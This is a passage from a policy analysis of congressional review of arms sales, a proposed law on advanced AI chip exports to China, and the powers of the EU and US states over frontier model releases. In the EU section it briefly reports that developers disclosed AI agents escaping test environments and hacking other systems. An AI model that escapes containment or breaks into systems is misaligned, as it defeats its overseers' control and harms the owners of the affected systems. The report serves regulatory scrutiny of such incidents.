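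A later hold, on a sale of F-16s to Turkey, lasted about a year. Turkey asked for the jets in October 2021, and the Biden administration informally notified the committees in January 2023. According to media reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* (2023), the package included 40 new aircraft, upgrades for 79 older ones, 900 missiles and 800 bombs, for about $20 billion. Tiered review went far beyond the usual 20 to 40 days because several members of Congress wanted Turkey to let Finland and Sweden into NATO first. Some also objected to Turkish flights over Greek territory.

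Turkey approved Finland's membership in March 2023 and Sweden's in January 2024. On January 26, hours after Turkey delivered the Swedish documents to Washington, the State Department formally notified Congress of the sale, by then worth $23 billion, according to PBS News. Risch's conditions, set out in a letter released by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2024), were confirmation that the documents had arrived and a promise that the department would follow the usual review process in future. Neither condition mentioned the S-400.

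In this case the buyer did what the committees wanted, but it's hard to say how much the hold contributed. President Biden also wanted Sweden in NATO, so the hold gave American diplomats something to bargain with. OPB's *The State Department allows the sale of F-16 jets to Turkey* (2024) also credits those diplomats with easing the tension between Turkey and Greece. Biden didn't wait for the committees to finish. Two days before Risch cleared the sale, the president wrote to him that the administration intended to notify Congress of it.

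The executive can also delay sales. Risch complained in the same letter that the committees had cleared a sale of F-35s to Greece in May 2023, but that the administration then took more than six months to formally notify Congress of it.

### The F-16s for Pakistan

Objections in Congress to subsidising Pakistan's F-16s ended that sale in late May 2016, 11 weeks after the Senate had refused to block it. But Pakistan could still have bought the planes at full price, so the case is a poor guide to buyers who don't need a subsidy, such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

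### The 2019 emergency

By late March 2019, committee leaders were holding 16 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The two countries had been fighting in Yemen since 2015, and their coalition's airstrikes had killed or injured thousands of civilians, some of them probably with American-made guided bombs. The murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi by Saudi agents in October 2018 added to the opposition to the sales. But the committees let air and missile defence systems through because Saudi Arabia was unlikely to use them in Yemen.

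Secretary of State Mike Pompeo asked for ways to proceed with the sales, and on April 3 officials suggested declaring an emergency. On May 4, after reading drafts of the declaration, Pompeo told them to finish the process by May 24. He signed the declaration on the evening of May 23. It covered 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan, worth about $8.1 billion. Committee leaders had placed holds on 15 of them, and six of those holds were more than a year old.

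Pompeo cited threats from Iran, including drone and missile attacks on Saudi Arabia and the UAE by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that Iran supports. Officials later said Iranian activity had increased around the time Pompeo signed. But four sources told CNN that Pompeo had already decided to declare an emergency and pushed officials to justify it. The dates partly support their account, because officials spent 50 days preparing a declaration that would avoid a 30-day wait. If the State Department had ignored the holds and formally notified Congress on April 3, the review period would have ended on May 3. The declaration therefore saved little or no time, but it prevented Congress from voting before the executive could issue licences.

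The Senate still passed resolutions against all 22 transfers on June 20. On July 17 the House passed three of them, covering guided bombs and related technology for Saudi Arabia and the UAE. President Trump vetoed all three on July 24, and the Senate failed to override him on July 29. By then the State Department had issued all 13 export licences that American companies needed.

### What the inspector general found

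The State Department's inspector general reviewed the declaration at the request of members of Congress. The department redacted parts of the report published in August 2020, so Eliot Engel (2020), who by then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sent its members the full text.

The inspector general's office concluded that Pompeo had followed the law, after checking that he had sent Congress the required notices and written justification. It did not judge whether there had been an emergency, a term the AECA leaves undefined. An executive with a weak case for urgency can therefore pass this kind of review by completing the paperwork. The office also found that the department had not fully assessed the risk to civilians from the guided bombs.

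The hidden passages included figures on deliveries. When the office did its review, between October and December 2019, buyers had received everything they ordered in only four of the 22 transfers. The eight government-to-government sales were worth $3.9 billion, but buyers had signed and paid toward contracts worth only $20 million. One buyer had rejected the American offer. Officials expected deliveries for at least five of the transfers to begin in 2020 or later.

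These figures weaken the claim that the sales couldn't wait 30 days. The department's best answer is that the most urgent items arrived quickly, with guided bombs among the first deliveries. R. Clarke Cooper, the assistant secretary responsible, also argued that the declaration itself was "perhaps the most major 'deliverable'", according to CNN's *State Dept watchdog finds Saudi arms sale was legal* (2020). He seems to have meant that it signalled American support against Iran. It may have, but the AECA allows a waiver when an emergency requires the sale itself, and a president could use the same reasoning to justify sales to almost any ally.

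The inspector general also found that the holds had never covered smaller transfers. Since January 2017 the department had approved 4,221 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, worth $11.2 billion, that were too small to require notice to Congress. Some contained parts for guided bombs, which officials kept approving while the committees held larger sales of similar items. The average transfer was worth about $2.7 million, far below the lowest threshold for major weapons, so most were probably routine orders rather than large sales split up to avoid review. Together, though, they were worth more than all 22 transfers in the emergency declaration.

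### Emergency waivers for Ukraine and Israel, 2022 to 2024

Secretary of State Antony Blinken used the waiver five times, three of them for Ukraine: ammunition in April 2022, support for an air-defence system in April 2024, and three rocket launchers in May 2024.

The other two were for Israel. On December 8, 2023, two months after the Hamas attack, Blinken approved nearly 14,000 rounds of tank ammunition worth more than $106 million. On December 29 he approved $147.5 million of fuses, charges and other parts for artillery shells, according to PBS News' *The Biden administration once again bypasses Congress on an emergency weapons sale* (2023).

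These waivers were easier to defend than Pompeo's because Ukraine and Israel were at war, and an army may need ammunition within weeks. The committees also do not seem to have been the obstacle. Risch, who supported using the waiver for Israel, complained that the administration had submitted sales for informal review and then withdrawn them after the committees had cleared them.

### Overridden holds and emergencies since 2025

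In February 2025 the Trump administration bypassed the committees in two ways. In one, according to Khawam, it formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a hold, which at least left Congress its review period.

On February 28 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared an emergency and skipped the review period as well. The declaration covered nearly $3 billion in sales to Israel, including more than 35,500 bombs, according to the Associated Press (2025).

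Rubio made at least three more declarations during the war with Iran in 2026:

- On March 6 he approved nearly $660 million of weapons for Israel. Reuters (2026) reports that they included 12,000 of the 1,000-pound bombs that Senator Sanders later tried to block.
- About two weeks later he approved more than $20 billion of weapons for the UAE, Kuwait and Jordan. Mediaite's *Trump Admin Uses Wartime Powers to Sidestep Congress* puts the total at $23 billion and adds that Congress was still reviewing some of these sales and had never formally received others.
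- On May 1 he approved sales to Israel and four Gulf states. The administration announced $8.6 billion of them, as Breaking Defense's *US clears $8.6 billion arms sales to Middle East countries* (2026) reported at the time. The real total was $25.8 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Approves $25.8 Billion in Weapons Push for Mideast Nations* (2026).

The three declarations of 2026 covered at least $46 billion of arms, more than five times the value of the 2019 package.

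The administration argued that Iran was attacking the buyers, a much stronger claim to an emergency than Pompeo had in 2019. But many of the weapons hadn't been built yet. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that of the dozen sales to the UAE, Kuwait and Jordan, only one included equipment ready for immediate export (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks Calls out Trump Admin* (2026)). Signing early can move a buyer up the production queue, but a delay of 15 or 30 days makes little difference when manufacturing takes years. The case for urgency was stronger for some of the bombs for Israel, which came from existing stocks.

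Responsible Statecraft's *Emergency waivers move arms for Israel, UAE to speed lane* quotes Elias Yousif of the Stimson Center, who asked whether there are "simply more emergencies" or whether the executive is turning an exceptional power into a normal one. The number of declarations has risen. The table counts all sales the executive approved on one occasion as a single declaration.

| Decade | Known emergency declarations | Buyers |
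|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 1 | North Yemen |
| 1980s | 1 | Saudi Arabia |
| 1990s | 1 | Saudi Arabia |
| 2000s | 0 | |
| 2010s | 1 | Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan |
| 2020s, to early December 2026 | At least 9 | Ukraine (3), Israel (4), Gulf states and other Middle Eastern partners (2) |

The figures up to 2019, which come from the inspector general, may be slightly too low, because the Congressional Research Service also lists Israel and Kuwait among the earlier buyers. One of the missing cases may be President George W. Bush's rush of munitions to Israel in 2006, which relied on a similar power in a different law. Even if one or two cases are added, the executive declared more emergencies between 2022 and 2026 than in the previous four decades.

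More wars explain part of the increase. But the executive has also faced few consequences for using the waiver. Despite the threats after 2019, Congress did not abolish it, and no court has ruled on what counts as an emergency in these cases.

### The hold of September 2026

On September 15, 2026, the administration informally told the committees that it planned to sell Israel 40,000 bombs of 2,000 pounds each, for $2.8 billion. Meeks placed a hold the next day. He said the administration had not given enough assurance that Israel would use the bombs lawfully in crowded parts of Gaza and Lebanon (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks Places Hold on Trump Administration’s $2.8 Billion Bomb Sale to Israel*, 2026).

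ABC News' *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration’s plan to sell heavy bombs* (2026) predicted that Meeks's hold would probably make no difference, because Rubio could declare another emergency. Meeks also had weak support in Congress, where only 36 senators had voted in April to block smaller bombs for Israel.

No outcome appears to be public as of early December, 11 weeks later. The administration may be negotiating with Meeks, or it may not have been ready to go ahead, so outsiders can't tell whether the hold is delaying the sale.

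### Sales that never reach Congress

The same uncertainty affects the whole history of arms-sale review. Suppose officials consider 100 sales, and Congress has the votes to block ten of them. If the officials can predict this, they drop the ten and propose the other 90, and Congress blocks nothing. If Congress instead lacks the votes to block any, the officials propose all 100, and Congress again blocks nothing. A record of zero blocked sales fits both cases, so it doesn't show how much influence Congress has.

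Congress was not responsible for every sale that fell through, either. Turkey's years of talks to buy Patriot air-defence missiles from the United States failed at least partly because Turkey wanted more of the technology than American officials would share. Turkey also asked for American armed drones in the late 2000s and did not get them. Some members of Congress reportedly opposed that sale, but few American allies were receiving armed drones at the time, so the executive may have had its own doubts.

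Known holds are also an unrepresentative sample, because most holds are confidential and outsiders hear mainly about the ones that someone leaks or announces. Defense News needed half a dozen anonymous sources to uncover the freeze on Turkey. Members who want credit for a hold have a reason to talk about it, while officials who quietly changed a sale usually have no such reason.

The best evidence that holds matter comes from 2019, when the executive stopped respecting them. Pompeo declared an emergency, and 15 held transfers went ahead at once. The State Department had wanted to make those sales and had been waiting for the committees, in six cases for over a year. This is direct evidence that holds delay sales, but it comes from only a few buyers in one period and doesn't cover sales that officials never proposed.

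The inspector general's count is probably the closest thing to a systematic measurement of holds, but the office was investigating one declaration and didn't try to estimate how many sales Congress deters. Estimating that would require the State Department's confidential record of informal notices, with the date of each hold and any changes to the sale. Even that record would leave out sales that officials abandoned before telling the committees.

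## What would arms-sale review do if applied to AI chip exports?

The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Bureau of Industry and Security to notify Congress at least 30 days before it licenses an advanced AI chip for China or another adversary. Its sponsor, Representative Brian Mast of Florida, chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which already reviews arms sales. He said that Congress should oversee these chips "just as it does with arms sales" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, 2025). But later versions of the bill would also ban sales of the newest chips, which the Arms Export Control Act doesn't do for any class of weapon sold to allies. That ban would probably affect exports more than the review would.

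### Which chips and buyers the bill covers

The *AI OVERWATCH Act*, as Mast introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on December 18, 2025, applies only to chips designed or marketed for data centres. A chip needs review if it meets any of several thresholds. The main one is a score of at least 4,800 for total processing performance, which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip with a lower score also needs review if its performance is high enough relative to its area, so a company can't avoid review by replacing one large chip with several small ones.

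Nvidia's H200 scores nearly 16,000. The H20 scores less than 2,400, but the bill also requires review for chips with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second. The H20 has about 4,000, so the bill would probably cover it too.

The countries are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The first version also included Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. Later versions instead let the Secretary of State add other countries that are under a US arms embargo. The requirement covers buyers located in these countries and buyers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one, so BIS would also have to notify Congress if a Chinese company bought chips for its own data centre in Malaysia.

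Unlike the AECA, the bill has no minimum value, so a chipmaker couldn't avoid review by splitting an order. The bill also forbids general licences that cover many sales, so BIS couldn't use them to reduce its workload.

### What BIS would have to certify

BIS would send a copy of the licence application to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, with the number of chips, the final user and the licence conditions. It would also have to certify several things about the sale. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) has the longer list:

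- The licence has verifiable and enforceable ways to ensure that the user has not supported, and will not support, an adversary's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities.
- The US government has "no information indicating" that the user has done so or will do so.
- The sale won't harm the defense industrial base, including the supply of chips to American customers.
- The sale won't harm the US lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power.
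- The sale won't harm national security.

BIS would have to attach the analysis behind each of these. The bill would make the government vouch for the promises about the buyer, most of which the exporter makes under BIS's January 2026 rule.

Read literally, these certifications would rule out most sales to China. The Defense Department already lists Tencent as a Chinese military company, so it's hard to see how BIS could certify that the government has no information against it. Any sale to China also narrows the American lead in installed computing power, if only slightly. But BIS would decide how to read these requirements, so an administration determined to sell could treat a small effect as no effect. Probably nobody could sue over a doubtful certification, because export-control law exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review. Members of Congress would at least have a signed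 document to question officials about, which they didn't have when BIS licensed the H200.

### How Congress could object

The main versions of the bill differ in whether and how Congress could vote on a licence. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Senate bill on April 30, 2026. In June, Mast offered a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the annual defense bill.

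| | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before BIS approves a licence | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days, or 60 in summer |
| Clause on a joint resolution of disapproval | Yes | No | Yes |
| Special procedure for reaching a vote | Yes, copied from the AECA | No | No |
| Ban on the newest chips | No | Yes | Yes |
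| When BIS may start changing the thresholds | 18 months after a required strategy | 24 months after the strategy | 24 months after the strategy |
| Emergency waiver | No | No | No |

The Senate bill gives Congress notice and time but no procedure for blocking a licence. Congress can always pass a law against a particular export, so the lack of a procedure matters less than it seems to. The AECA adds Senate rules that let any senator get a resolution out of committee and onto the floor without a filibuster. Mast's first version adopted those rules. His June amendment kept the joint resolution but dropped the rules, so in practice it would give Congress little more power than the Senate bill.

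If a resolution to block a chip sale could be filibustered, the result wouldn't change when the president wants the sale, since opponents with the 67 senators needed to override a veto also have the 60 needed to end debate. But senators would lose the power to force a vote. Bernie Sanders used that power to make the Senate vote on bombs for Israel, although Senate leaders opposed him. Without the special rules, a committee chair could prevent any vote on a chip licence by not scheduling it.

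The June amendment also bars a joint resolution from revealing anything about a licence except the type and quantity of chips and the final user, presumably to protect the companies' commercial secrets.

The longer summer period fixes a flaw in the AECA, whose review period can run out while Congress is away. Under the later versions, BIS must wait 60 days if it sends the notice between July 10 and September 7. But under the June amendment, a resolution still counts only if it is enacted within 30 days. A resolution enacted on day 45 would presumably stop the sale anyway, because it would itself be a law, but the drafters should correct the mismatch.

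### The ban on newer chips

The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on January 21, 2026, by 42 votes to 2, included a class of chips whose export BIS must always refuse. In the Senate bill and Mast's amendment, this class covers chips with a processing score of 21,000 or more, such as Nvidia's Blackwell models, and some smaller chips with very high performance for their size.

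The ban also covers most weaker chips if they are new, because the limit drops to a score of 4,800 for any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026. Khawam explains that the drafters wanted to stop chipmakers from designing products just below the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20. BIS could therefore still license H200 sales to China, but selling a new chip half as fast would be illegal.

Congress would review fewer sales over time, because the review applies mainly to the H200, AMD's MI325X and other chips already on the market, which companies will eventually stop making. New chips with low processing scores but fast memory would still need review, so a successor to the H20 might too. Most other new data-centre chips would be banned outright.

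The bill would also cancel existing licences for the chips it covers. BIS would have to refuse new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race with China, and none of the three texts sets a deadline for that strategy. An administration that wanted to sell would therefore have a strong reason to write it quickly, but one that didn't could keep exports frozen by not sending it.

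The ban on the newest chips has no emergency waiver. Khawam defends this by arguing that no plausible emergency would require sending advanced chips to China, Russia or Iran, whereas an ally under attack may need weapons at once. That seems right, and the lack of a waiver for the reviewable chips is just as important. Secretaries of state have declared at least nine emergencies since 2022 to avoid congressional review of arms sales, but the Commerce Secretary could not do the same for chips.

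### The exemption for trusted American companies

The same bill would loosen controls on exports to most other countries. An American cloud provider could become a "trusted United States person" and send chips to its data centres abroad without the usual licence. The company would have to keep at least half its computing power in the United States, meet security standards and complete annual audits or attestations. Investors from countries of concern could own no more than 10 percent of it. The exemption would apply only while the company or its subsidiary owns and controls the chips, and it wouldn't cover exports to Hong Kong, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo.

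Khawam gives Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle as likely examples of trusted companies. The trusted-company provision is meant to get American hardware into allied countries before Chinese companies can supply an alternative. It also gives some large technology companies a reason to support the bill. The risk is that a Chinese customer rents the chips. The Senate bill requires trusted companies to have "robust know-your-customer standards", which Mast's first version did not, but it lets BIS decide what those standards are.

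### How the bill reached the defense package

Sponsors of the bill soon tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which presidents find hard to veto. On July 14, 2026, Banks announced that he had secured its inclusion in the Senate version (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). The announcement was somewhat premature, because the chip bill was in a package of amendments that the Senate hadn't adopted. On the same day, Democrats voted against starting debate on the defense bill because of the Iran war and the bill's cost. The package also shortened the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months, according to a news report republished by Banks' office (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)). By mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee,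 according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Megaspeed then changed the politics. On November 10, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that three chip measures might go into the defense bill. The other two are the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track chips abroad, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. On November 12, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he favoured limiting China's access and saw "a developing consensus in Congress".

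Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills.

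As of December 4, the AI OVERWATCH Act was not law, and both chambers still had to pass the defense bill and send it to the president. Faisal reports that the agreed version of the bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and address Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. Whether senators could force a vote within those 30 days depended on the bill's final text, which Congress had not yet published.

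### The White House and Nvidia

David Sacks had objected to the bill early on, but in mid-July the administration still had no public position on the three chip bills. Banks says the ban would write President Trump's own policy into law. That is accurate for Blackwell chips, but the dispute is mainly about older ones. In late November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions on those were needed, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

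Nvidia's stated position has changed more. Huang publicly opposed the bill in January. A few days before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on it within two days, and two made the same typing error. Khawam notes that several had ties to a public relations firm that had previously run undisclosed paid campaigns. But nobody has shown who paid for this one, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed any connection. In September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

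By December 3, Huang had returned as chief executive after a brief absence and was testifying before the Senate Banking Committee. In written testimony, he told senators that America should always get the most advanced chips first and that Nvidia's responsibility was to comply with whatever policy the government set (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?"

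Nvidia probably has less to lose than it did in January. It has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. It also needs to repair its standing with Congress. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that senators raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia board members. Huang still has support in the White House, and he told senators that Trump had called twice while he was out of the job.

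### Two other designs

Banks's earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have required chipmakers to fill orders from American customers before selling advanced chips to countries of concern. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of that year's defense bill. Warren, a supporter, said it would address American companies' long waits for chips (Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025)). According to MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, Nvidia was then developing the B30A for China, a Blackwell chip more powerful than the H20. Negotiators later removed the GAIN AI Act from the defense bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House.

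The GAIN AI Act would have made exports to China depend on how many chips American companies wanted to buy, rather than giving anyone a veto in the usual sense. During a shortage, this rule could have blocked almost every sale without a decision by BIS or Congress. If American demand fell, it would have allowed exports even to a buyer with links to the Chinese army. The rule would have protected the supply of chips at home, but it is a poor security test. Part of the idea survives in BIS's January rule, which forbids exports that delay American orders, and in the AI OVERWATCH Act's certification about supply.

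The No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act goes further than either bill by requiring Congress to approve each shipment. This would solve the main weakness of arms-sale review, but it would come very close to a ban. One licence can cover several shipments, so Congress would have to vote even more often than if it approved licences. It would be simpler for members who want a ban to pass one.

### How chips differ from weapons

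In an arms sale, Congress usually reviews a distinct package for a particular government. Chip sales are more numerous and more alike. If BIS sent Congress all of the roughly 100 extra applications a year that it expected from its January rule, the committees would receive about two notices a week, many for the same chip and similar buyers. A member who opposed H200 sales in general would have to contest each one separately. If Congress blocked one order, the seller could apply again for a different customer. Members would probably concentrate on a few large or suspicious sales and let the rest through.

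Buyers can also use chips without importing them, which isn't true of most weapons. The December, April and June versions of the bill require review when a Chinese company acquires chips, but not when it rents them from a non-Chinese owner. Reuters reported in November that Chinese AI companies were already trying to rent Nvidia computing power abroad because they expected tighter rules. If Congress blocked shipments without controlling rentals, some of the computing would move abroad. BIS's November rule on foreign data centres closes part of this gap, and the remote-access language in the defense package may close more, but BIS could weaken its own rule without asking Congress.

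A particular chip's importance also changes within a year or two. *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), by the advocacy group FDD Action, cites Chris McGuire's estimate that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. A 30-day wait does a chipmaker little harm, but a threshold that is sensible in 2026 may be far too strict by 2029.

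Congress would also have fewer chances to intervene after approval than it does with weapons. Some weapons take years to build, and Congress can block the sale until delivery. Afterwards the buyer often needs American parts and upgrades for decades, which is why committee leaders could put pressure on Turkey over jets it already owned. A chipmaker with chips in stock can deliver soon after BIS issues the licence, and the buyer depends much less on the chipmaker afterwards.

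The procedure may work better for chips in one respect. Most large arms sales go to allies, and many members of Congress who dislike a sale still don't want to insult the buyer. Few members have that concern about China. The House committee's vote for the AI OVERWATCH Act was far above the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Supporters also have a strong argument in FDD Action's estimate, which again cites McGuire, that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028 or 2029. A president might therefore hesitate to propose a very large sale.

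Still, voting for a procedure is easier than using it against a president of one's own party. No Republican senator used the arms-sale procedure to oppose the June 2025 arms sales to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Republican senators would face similar pressure over a chip sale announced as part of a trade agreement with Beijing.

### Khawam's argument about informal consultation

Khawam argues that the AI OVERWATCH Act copies the least important part of arms-sale review. Thirty days is too short for Congress to assess a complex sale and pass a law against it. Most of the useful work happens earlier, during tiered review, and the bill has no such stage. Khawam fears that Congress would have to either let through exports it hadn't had time to evaluate or block them on incomplete information.

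Khawam doesn't want to write informal consultation into the bill, because its value depends on being voluntary and confidential. But the bill is meant to restrain an administration that opposes the policy behind it, so officials may not cooperate. Khawam concludes that the review's effectiveness would depend on customs that Congress can't create by law.

This argument is convincing about the 30 days, but it may understate what the certifications would add. In an ordinary arms sale, the committees have to ask for much of the detail, whereas BIS would have to send the application, the conditions and its analysis with every notice. Staff would also see many similar cases, so they could learn quickly which buyers and conditions deserve attention. But the Senate Banking Committee doesn't handle arms sales, so it has no established practice of informal review to extend to chips.

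Khawam also thinks there is a strong case for replacing the ban on frontier chips with the same review, including informal holds but no emergency waiver. Officials could then quietly drop a sale after learning that Congress objected. The rules could also adapt if the threat changed, whereas a ban can outlast the reasons for it because laws are hard to repeal. But if the executive didn't cooperate, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a Blackwell sale. Khawam acknowledges that the drafters probably didn't think they could count on that cooperation.

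### The satellite precedent

Congress once applied a rigid export law to commercial satellites. President Clinton had moved control of satellite exports to the Commerce Department in 1996. But American satellite makers had helped China investigate failed rocket launches in the mid-1990s, and members of Congress feared that the advice would also improve Chinese missiles. In the 1998 defense bill, Congress returned control to the State Department and required officials to treat the satellites as weapons, starting in March 1999.

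The licensing requirement applied to every country, so an American company needed State Department approval to sell an ordinary communications satellite to a British or Canadian operator. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space responded by advertising satellites with no American parts covered by the rules. Chinese operators bought some and launched them on Chinese rockets.

The cost to American industry is disputed. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents manufacturers, estimated in 2012 that they had lost $21 billion in satellite revenue between 1999 and 2009, or about $1.9 billion a year, along with about 9,000 jobs a year. In a government survey published in 2007, space companies attributed a much smaller loss to export controls, roughly $600 million a year in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. Both figures depend on what would have happened without the law, which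 is hard to know because demand for communications satellites collapsed after the dot-com boom and European manufacturers were improving anyway. The industry also had a reason to prefer a high estimate, since it was lobbying for repeal.

Congress gave the president authority to loosen satellite export controls in January 2013, more than 14 years after imposing them, but kept the ban on exports to China. The main changes took effect in late 2014.

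The satellite case supports Khawam's worry that a law can outlast its justification, but it is weaker evidence against banning chip sales to China. Much of the commercial damage came from restricting satellite sales to friendly countries, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would make chip sales to such countries easier. China could also buy a comparable satellite in Europe, whereas Huawei's chips are well behind Nvidia's and Chinese factories can't make enough of them. If Huawei catches up, the satellite case will become stronger evidence against a ban.

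The chip bill is also easier to adjust. After the initial period, BIS could change the thresholds without a new law, provided that a majority of the agencies on its Operating Committee agreed, officials consulted Congress for 30 days and the change wouldn't harm national security. If the initial period were limited to 18 months, a change could come as early as mid-2028, while Trump is still president, though in the published texts the period begins only when the administration submits its strategy. Chipmakers would need to persuade only the executive, whereas the satellite makers had to wait for Congress to act. Congress could again stop a change only by passing a law.

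## Who can stop the release of a frontier model?

American developers normally decide when to release a model, and no federal law expressly gives anyone else a veto. The chip bills wouldn't change that. But in June 2026 the executive branch used export controls to make Anthropic take two models offline. Since August, the European Commission has had the power to restrict or withdraw models in the European Union. By early December, members of Congress had written several bills and drafts that would create a formal veto in the United States.

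### The European Commission

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer doesn't need approval before it releases a model. It has to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the law's threshold for "systemic risk", which normally means that training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. If the Commission thinks something is wrong, it can act in stages under Articles 91 to 94 and 101 of the act:

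1. The Commission's AI Office asks the developer for documents and information, sometimes after an informal dialogue.
2. If the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
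3. The Commission can then request that the developer comply with the law, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The developer can respond first, and it can offer commitments that the Commission may make binding.
4. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

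The developer can challenge these decisions in the EU courts, but the challenge doesn't suspend a decision unless a judge orders it.

The Commission can have a model withdrawn, but the developer can release it and keep selling it while the Commission investigates. This power would therefore do little about weights that have already been published.

The Commission does not appear to have restricted or withdrawn any model yet. By mid-October 2026 it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), which cites Euronews. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the law doesn't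 cover these incidents because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the Commission has much less power over a model inside the company than over the same model once it is on sale.

### California, New York and Illinois

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the conservative-leaning think tank American Enterprise Institute, compares the three state laws on frontier AI. All three rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reporting, and none sets up an office that approves releases.

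California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

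The California law gives the state a little indirect power over releases. A large developer has to follow its own framework, so if it has promised there not to release a model above a certain level of risk and releases one anyway, the attorney general can sue. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken the promise, as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

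New York came closer to a prohibition when its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred a developer from deploying a model if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and made the law more like California's. The final law takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

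AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Many advocacy groups want more. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen argued that the government should set binding safety standards and require independent testing. These positions are closer than they look, since regulators can use disclosures to learn which standards would be useful. But disclosure stops a release only if the developer holds back out of embarrassment or fear of lawsuits.

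### The White House's voluntary arrangement

On paper, the June 2026 executive order leaves the release decision to the developer, which can refuse to give the government early access to a model, or provide access and then release the model even if officials object.

In practice, OpenAI delayed a broad release when the US government asked. It had planned to open its GPT-5.6 model to everyone on launch day but began with a small group of partners instead. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said it was "at the request of the US government", according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The think tank argues that the episode made government approval a normal part of releasing a frontier model.

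That may overstate a single case, but OpenAI had a good reason to cooperate, because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

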